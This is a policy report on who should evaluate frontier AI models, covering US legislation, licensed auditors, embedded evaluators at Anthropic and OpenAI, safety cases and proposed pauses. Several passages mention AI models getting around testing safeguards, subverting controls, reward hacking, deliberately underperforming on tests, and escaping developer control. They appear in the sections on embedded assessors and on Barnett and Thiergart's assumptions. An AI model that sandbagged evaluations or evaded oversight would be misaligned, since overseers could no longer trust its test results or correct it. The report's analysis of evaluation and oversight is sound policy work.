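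The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, is the most ambitious plan in Congress. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years and let the centre charge large developers fees, up to the cost of its work. Some of the director's 27 duties concern testing, but others include detecting AI-generated images, examining the supply of computer chips and listing occupations for training. The centre would also license private auditors. With all these duties, it could have less money for testing out of $100 million than IFP's centre would have out of $84 million.

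The draft stalled because it would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. One part, the FRONTIER Act, covers audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), with requirements that would depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

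A different bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre a basis in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. The amount reflects a House procedural rule that, Transformer reports, prevents a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Congress would still have to provide the money through separate legislation.

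Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient". He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts the centre can hire. In July he repeated that the centre needed close to $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it would benefit from more resources. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also quotes the committee's leading Democrat supporting an increase. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre, according to ABC News.

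Agreement on the principle has not produced a law. Congress had stalled on AI legislation by mid-September, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Money per year | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a federal loan | None |
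| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Legal basis for the centre |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Basic tests and standards |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing, more work on Chinese models |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Secure site, direct line to the president |
| IFP, full version | $84 million | Frequent tests of more risks |
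| Obernolte and Trahan | $100 million, plus fees | Many new duties, licensing of auditors |

IFP also lists ways to find money without a new appropriation. The administration could shift money from NIST's research account of about $1.1 billion, or use a Commerce Department fund for one-off investments. Congress could create a foundation through which companies and charities would support NIST's work. IFP intends the foundation's money for fellowships and partnerships, with public funds still paying for the core testing. An evaluator that relied on developers' donations would lose much of its independence from their commercial interests.

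### Research centres as a second opinion

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research and development centres to check the NSA's classified hacking benchmark. These centres do long-term technical work for the government under special contracts, and they include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by MITRE.

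The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's procedure for approving cloud computing services. If the NSA's benchmark gave a model too few attempts at each task, for instance, an assessor with the right clearances could catch the mistake before officials relied on the score.

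The research centres don't depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. They also have secure buildings and staff who have worked on AI and cybersecurity. The federation gives this as its answer to the complaint that another assessor would add cost and delay. The assessor would still add some delay, and its work would have to fit into the 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409.

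The centres are less independent of the government than of the developers. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The assessors would be well placed to catch a technical error but less likely to challenge a policy the department favoured. Also sending the assessor's report to a congressional committee would reduce this problem without making the benchmark public.

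### Pay and political control

The most common practical objection is that governments can't hire the people they need. Kratsios told Congress that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to serve "tours of duty", short periods in government between other jobs. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would allow the centre to pay technical staff up to the vice-president's official salary, which is below $300,000. This limit is well above IFP's standard rate but far below what leading developers pay.

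Some good researchers have joined the centre despite the lower pay. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. A few dozen people may accept lower pay for the sake of the work, but it is less certain that 185 would. Testers on short tours of duty may also hesitate to embarrass a company they expect to return to.

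Political interference is a harder objection to answer. The White House removed the director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after he had served for four days. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher, was part of the reason. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page section about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

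Supporters reply that a law would protect the centre. It would make the centre harder to abolish, and stability might help with hiring. But the Obernolte and Trahan draft would not have protected Burns, because it lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the director and sets no fixed term or limits on dismissal. The centre's legal basis would also expire after three years. The draft's better protection is that it requires a yearly report to two congressional committees, and the report must include any new model capabilities that affect national security. To suppress such a finding, the White House would have to keep it out of a report that Congress was expecting.

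### Access and the Commerce Department

More staff would be of limited use without models to test, and the American centre can test only what developers agree to provide.

Britain's experience is the best reply to this objection. The UK institute also has no power to demand access, yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models list several weaknesses that it found. According to Transformer, the reports list none found by the American centre. Better resources can evidently produce better results under voluntary agreements, at least while companies cooperate.

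The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the White House study whether the government needs new powers. These could include compulsory access to models for safety tests, and incident reporting backed by subpoenas, like those of the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. Neither the EU nor the UK has yet combined compulsory access with a large technical staff, so nobody knows how well that would work.

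Obernolte and Trahan take the opposite approach. If a company shared information about an activity with the centre, their draft would bar every government in the United States from using that information to regulate the activity. This would make companies more willing to share. But if a developer provided a model and the centre found that the model could shut down a power grid, a court might have to decide whether that finding counts as information the company shared. If it does, regulators would know about the danger but be unable to use the evidence.

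The centre's place in the Commerce Department is another source of conflict, because the department exists mainly to promote economic growth and its leaders may not welcome a finding that delays an important American product. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to a separate agency within the department. Some members of Congress have discussed other departments. Energy has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, while State and Defense know more about diplomacy and military uses.

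Each alternative to NIST has drawbacks. The centre would probably publish even less in the Defense Department than it does now, and companies might share less with an agency that also buys weapons. NIST has written technical standards that companies trust, including those for encryption. The Energy Department looks like the best alternative for tests that need secret weapons data, but the centre could get much of that benefit through a formal partnership without moving. Any move would also take time from a small staff, and a new department could not protect the centre from a White House that wanted to control it.

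### Sharing an evaluator between countries

Few countries could afford their own testing institute on the scale IFP proposes, but twenty countries sharing the cost equally would each pay about $4.2 million a year. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for international cooperation on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the text of the appeal, refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal, including those of Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

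Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders want mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models. Such a body could give smaller countries test results that didn't come from a company or a rival power. It could also notice when similar incidents occurred in several countries.

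However, an international body would lack some of a government evaluator's advantages. Governments rarely share their best intelligence about attackers, and they would be especially reluctant to share it with an organisation whose members may include those attackers. They would be just as reluctant to let it hold a model's weights. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the body would also need those two governments to allow access. Shared test methods and incident reports are more realistic starting points than an international laboratory.

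A smaller step followed on 9 November, when Finland joined other governments, researchers and leading AI companies in a declaration in Paris. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Including companies helps because they control access to the models, but a pledge gives nobody the right to inspect them.

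Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. As a set of principles, it would probably let each country decide who carries out the checks, and many countries have no public evaluator to do them.

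## The case for licensed outside auditors

Most countries have no public evaluator, and the American one cannot match private salaries. Some policymakers would therefore have independent verifiers do the testing, rather than the government or the developer. Under their approach, the government decides what developers must achieve and licenses verifiers to check that they have. Officials then supervise a few verifiers instead of testing every model.

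Supporters argue that a private verifier can hire faster than a government because it sets its own salaries. It can also specialise. One firm might employ only biologists who know how weapons programmes fail, and another only specialists in breaking into company networks. If several verifiers compete, one with outdated tests can lose its customers or its licence, whereas a government laboratory in the same position may well keep its budget.

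Private money is already available. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times the American centre's budget.

Outside audits also have wide political support. California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which leading developers pledged to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.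 Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined, and licensing is one way to define them.

### From licence to audit under the federal draft

The discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan contains a detailed licensing scheme. It would apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The scheme has six steps:

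1. An organisation applies to the American testing centre with a plan. The plan sets out its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will check that a developer has fixed a problem. To grant a licence, the centre's director must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate for every category of catastrophic risk.
2. The developer chooses a licensed auditor and hires it, within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that.
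3. The auditor can ask for unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to systems. The developer may set security rules, but the auditor must describe any important limit on its access in its report.
4. The auditor judges whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, and whether that framework is good enough. It sends its report to the centre and recommends corrections.
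5. The developer responds within 30 days, and the auditor gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
6. If new evidence undermines an earlier finding, the auditor has seven days to tell the centre.

The fourth step goes further than the Illinois audit, which checks only compliance.

The public would learn little from these audits. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information law, and the centre would publish only summaries of findings across all audits. State attorneys general could request the full reports.

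The draft would make the audit compulsory but leave the developer largely free to ignore the result. A developer that refused to hire an auditor or withheld records could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the draft lists no penalty for rejecting the auditor's recommendations. The developer would only have to tell the auditor which corrections, if any, it had made. The director could write rules that make some corrections mandatory, though the draft gives the centre no explicit power to stop a release.

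The auditor would be largely protected from lawsuits over a bad audit. Suppose it misses an obvious flaw, and the model later carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of damage and kills several hospital patients. The hospital could not sue the auditor for its losses. The patients' families could sue, but they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and carelessness would not be enough. The likely reason for this immunity is that few firms could get insurance against a catastrophe. The main penalty for a bad audit would therefore be losing the licence, which the centre has the power to revoke.

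The standard auditors would have to apply is a deeper problem. The draft defines an acceptable level of protection as one that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An auditor would therefore need to know the probability of a catastrophe, which no existing test provides. Licensing would make auditors responsible for dealing with this evaluation gap, but would not by itself close it. No applicant could meet the licensing condition if the director took it literally. Under a looser reading, a licence would mean only that the auditor uses the best methods available, which is less than the public would assume.

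The scheme would also expire three years after enactment. The first audits would be due at the end of the first year, so each developer would go through only four or five. The centre would have to write the rules and license the first auditors within that first year.

### Certification in California, compulsory audits in Illinois

California already has part of such a system. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed two laws on outside auditors in September 2026. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for verifiers. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. This summary of the laws comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency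 Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff testified at hearings on the bills.

The two laws regulate who may carry out an audit but let developers decide whether to have one. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe any outside assessors it uses. Certification may still have some effect. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might prefer the one with a certified audit, and an insurer might charge that supplier less. But a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to commission an audit.

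Illinois law requires an annual audit of AI developers from January 2028, but it describes a profession that does not exist (Bramwell, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). California aims to certify verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*), so Illinois may need auditors just as California is approving its first ones. Virginia's legislators have asked a commission to recommend a licensing system, which they could consider in early 2027.

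A badly designed scheme could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that such a scheme could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company facing a lawsuit could point to a clean report from a certified auditor, even if the auditor had never examined the part of the system that failed.

### Assessors inside the companies

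Developers have begun to let in outside evaluators without waiting for a law to require it. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to placing evaluators among its staff. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators should work inside the company because a test shortly before release comes too late. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every running copy of a model. An outsider with access only to the model cannot check those procedures.

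Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Its main partner is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic lets METR see the evidence and publish conclusions. It is also working with Accenture and SecureBio.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms in detail. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

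OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, disclosed its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The lab will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

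| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| **Access** | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests, many records of past runs, safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
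| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto; METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Transluce controls the text and may say if restrictions affected its conclusions; it may not publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's redaction right is much broader, because almost everything an assessor sees inside a company is non-public. The ban on publishing results for internal-only models is also a serious limit. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will not see the results. The public also has the fewest other sources of information about these models, because existing state laws cover them poorly. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is part of the organisation under review.

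Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but considers the four partners credible and their planned work valuable. He adds that the programme may well satisfy the White House accord, whose terms are weaker than Altman's promise.

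The other published OpenAI terms are somewhat better. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Their access has agreed limits, but they may explain those limits publicly. Transluce likewise plans to report which requests OpenAI refused. A regulator could require such disclosures from every auditor at almost no cost, and they would help readers judge how much weight to give a favourable finding.

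### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it had staff inside the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of the February report, on the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automated research and development. The review covers only that risk and those models, so a licensing body could not treat it as approval of a more capable successor.

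METR issued two versions of that review, with an appendix explaining the review process and the differences between the versions. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated review anticipated, and promised another update if further changes materially affected its opinions. An auditor's opinion can go out of date when the company edits the document under review, so a licensing body would need auditors to name the version they assessed.

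METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risk of misalignment, in which AI agents used inside the companies pursue aims their developers did not intend. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers cannot check that statement, but without it they could not tell whether a redaction was minor or crucial.

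A certificate that said only "low risk" would leave out these details. A licensing body could prevent this by requiring auditors to state their conclusion, grounds and confidence separately.

### Whether auditors can be independent of the companies they examine

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, which can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them. Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but a company is most likely to accept that embarrassment when the finding is most damaging. The federal draft would solve this part of the problem by legally requiring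 companies to give auditors access.

However, the draft would let the developer choose its auditor. Suppose five licensed firms compete for a contract worth $10 million a year, and one is known for recommending delays. Without bribing anyone, the developer can hire one of the other four, and all five will notice that recommending delays can lose them work. The centre could instead assign auditors by lot and pay them from a fee on developers. That would remove the incentive to please the client, but also much of the competition that supporters count as an advantage of private auditors. Auditors could still compete on quality if the centre compared their work and dropped the weakest.

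Nonprofit assessors avoid some of this pressure. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot. Both still rely on developers for expensive computing. Stan reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model output, on credits that OpenAI paid for. Credits are less tempting than a fee because METR cannot keep them as income. But OpenAI could have prevented much of the investigation by refusing to pay for them.

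Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has acknowledged, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to decline to assess Anthropic.

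Critics also point to some assessors' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have funded much AI safety research. Shared donors and friends may influence which dangers an assessor looks for and how it judges them.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers know best where to look. That explains why assessors have ties to developers, but a licensing body would still have to decide which ties disqualify an assessor.

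Working inside a company could strengthen auditors' ties to it. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who go for drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. But he also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. The contact auditors need may therefore weaken their independence. Rotating auditors would reduce this risk, although each new team would have to learn how the company works. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods and requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest.

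### How many auditors there would need to be

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Apollo Research's review at OpenAI, which will take six people a total of 24 person-months, gives a rough idea of the staff this could require. If ten developers each needed a review of that size twice a year, the work would total 480 person-months, or 40 full-time specialists. Apollo's review covers only one danger, and adding biological weapons, hacking and manipulation at the same depth would raise the number to about 160 specialists, nearly twice the British institute's technical staff.

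An industry spending billions can reach that number, but probably not by 2028 if every auditor must have no ties to developers. Large consultancies could supply people faster. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI and is Anthropic's partner in the investment, so it may have more reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with developers.

Accountants and security assessors could also staff audits. Desai argues that an audit needs both these professionals, who know how to check controls and evidence, and technical evaluators, who understand how models behave. Accountants alone could establish that a developer ran every test it promised, but not that the tests were any good. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.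 Hugging Face is itself discussing an evaluator's role with Anthropic.

### What financial auditing does and does not prove

Supporters often compare AI auditors to accounting firms. The Transparency Coalition notes that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. On this view, auditors stay honest because they fear losing their reputations.

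The Enron case also supports the critics. Arthur Andersen had a reputation to protect, but it still approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. The US Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and by restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Both measures could apply to AI from the start. A licensing body could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests and bar auditors from designing controls that they later assess.

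Reputation is also likely to keep auditors careful less reliably in AI than in finance. Missing money usually comes to light when a company cannot pay its bills. A careless auditor of AI models could approve dangerous ones for years without a disaster, and its record would look as good as a careful competitor's. Its failure might come to light only through the catastrophe the audit was supposed to prevent. Inspectors would therefore have to judge auditors by their methods and by the near misses they overlook.

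### The EU's rules for outside evaluators

The EU's code of practice already calls for developers to use independent evaluators in many cases, so the AI Office has to decide who counts as one. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026), issued in June, invited experts to an online workshop on qualifications and independence, planned for July. The workshop was to cover evaluators that developers engage under the code, but not the scientific panel or the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

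The office chose participants partly for their experience evaluating models, so some of them may later have to meet the requirements they helped to write. That is hard to avoid in such a small field. The code excuses a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator, so strict rules on independence could give developers a reason not to use one. The office could reduce this risk by publishing a list of evaluators that meet its requirements, because a developer would then have to explain why none of them was suitable.

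The EU could also place its own officials inside companies, as bank regulators do. This would settle who pays the assessors and whom they answer to. But placing six officials at each of seven developers would take 42 people, about as many as work in the AI Office's whole safety unit. The AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model only under certain conditions, and gives it no express right to station staff at a developer.

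## The case for rules that do not depend on model tests

Self-assessment, government testing and private audits differ in who tests a frontier model, but all three make test results central to decisions about it. Two groups with opposite aims think the law should not yet rest on such results. One would make developers prove that a model is safe, so that serious doubt counts against training or releasing it. The other would address what people do with models, rather than the models themselves, through existing law, lawsuits and stronger defences.

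### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument that a specific system is safe enough for a stated use in particular conditions. The writers list the hazards, explain how the system prevents or contains each one, and give evidence for every step. They also state their assumptions and the limits within which the argument holds.

British nuclear operators must satisfy a regulator with a safety case before they can run a reactor. For a loss of cooling water, the case might describe the backup pumps, the chance that all of them fail together, and how much radioactive material the containment building would then hold back. If the argument depends on keeping the core below a certain temperature, that limit becomes an operating rule. The operator must also review the case periodically and revise it when the plant changes.

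Britain extended the safety case method to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But the method can fail. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan because of a hazard its safety case had missed, and all 14 people on board were killed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

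For an AI model, the main claim might be that customers cannot use it to shut down a power company's network. The developer could argue that the model lacks the ability. If the model has the ability, the developer would need to show that its filters stop attackers, that its staff would notice an attack in time, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters. The model's score on a hacking test would be one piece of evidence in this argument.

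The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is weak. When the European Commission has to show serious concern before it can demand that a developer reduce a risk, missing evidence helps the developer, whereas it would keep the model off the market if the developer had to prove safety. The best practical argument for moving the burden is that the developer, which has the most information and money, would then have a strong reason to improve the tests.

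### Which assumptions a developer could justify

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such a law could require a developer to publish the assumptions behind its model tests and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the justifications were inadequate or the tests revealed an unacceptable danger. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI.

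For a model that already exists, the argument needs three assumptions. The table gives Barnett and Thiergart's view of each.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant threat | May be possible to justify, but hard where attackers are states | Much harder, because a model may notice threats that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail at the real one | May be possible, if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | No clear way, because a model may find a route that does not need the tested skill |
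| Testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability | May be possible, if testers get more access than attackers | No clear way, because a model may underperform on purpose |

Assessing future models requires further assumptions. A model can be dangerous before its release, since someone may steal it or it may escape, so developers test earlier models for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. A developer that tests after every doubling of training compute has time to stop if the dangerous ability appears three doublings after the precursor, but gets no warning if both appear within the same doubling. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody can yet show that the interval between the two abilities is long enough, or even that it exists.

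### What evidence would be enough

Some developers could meet the burden easily. A company with a small model could show that older, widely used models can already do everything the small one can. To test for misuse by amateurs, a company could give expert testers a version of its model that does not refuse requests, better tools than amateurs have, and several months to work. If the experts still could not carry out an attack, it would be reasonable to conclude that amateurs could not either.

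Test results alone cannot prove that a highly capable agent will behave safely on its own. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one task in a million. Even if the agent never failed, the regulator would need about three million test tasks:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05

The test tasks would also have to resemble real work, and the agent would have to behave the same way in tests as in use. Aircraft engineers avoid running so many trials by estimating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody can do this with a model's parameters. A convincing case would probably have to include an explanation of why the model behaves as it does, or evidence that containment would prevent harm however the model behaved.

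For the most capable agents, then, the burden of proof would amount to a ban until the science improves. That does not make it a bad rule, but legislators who adopt it should say openly that they are imposing a moratorium. Otherwise developers may produce documents like the Nimrod safety case, and reviewers will be under pressure to accept them.

Even some people who want a slowdown doubt that safety cases are the way to get it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could enforce such a cap without deciding how dangerous any model is. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group says disputed judgements about blocking a model are unavoidable while risk assessment is so immature. It would still give the government the power to block models,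 because it trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

### Proposals to ban or pause development

The most far-reaching bill in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that it would cover systems already in use. Legislators who ban a capability still face part of the measurement problem, because somebody has to decide which models have it.

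A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue. A proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, therefore starts with an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. People would keep access to current, safe applications. The two governments do not trust each other, so verification is central to the plan. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries.

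On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits say in their complaint that "no other industry" may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

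- recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI
- work on superintelligence, or on artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most tasks
- deployment of advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deployment of models that break into other people's computers
- deployment of models that may get out of their developers' control

A court can deal with hacking fairly easily, because hacking is already illegal. Ruling that developing superintelligence is unlawful would be a much bigger step, because no statute prohibits it. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm has not happened yet.

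The plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders to show the danger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. That is a personal estimate rather than a measurement, but a company whose leader has said this would find it awkward to argue that the plaintiffs have no evidence of risk. No court had ruled on the request by 13 November.

In September, Florida's attorney general made a narrower request, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards.

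### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic has imposed a small version of the burden of proof on itself. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and protection against weight theft than were in place at the time. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

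Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland adds that the project's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic may lose six weeks against its competitors, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and the competitors do not have to stop.

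The group expects more from a waiting period, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has committed to 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that a law start with 60 to 90 days. The table gives the project's median estimates, all highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
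|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer period assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei would apply the period only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so somebody would have to measure those capabilities.

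Voluntary delays also depend on the company's own standard. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's concern has not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company has a reason to continue whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slow down.

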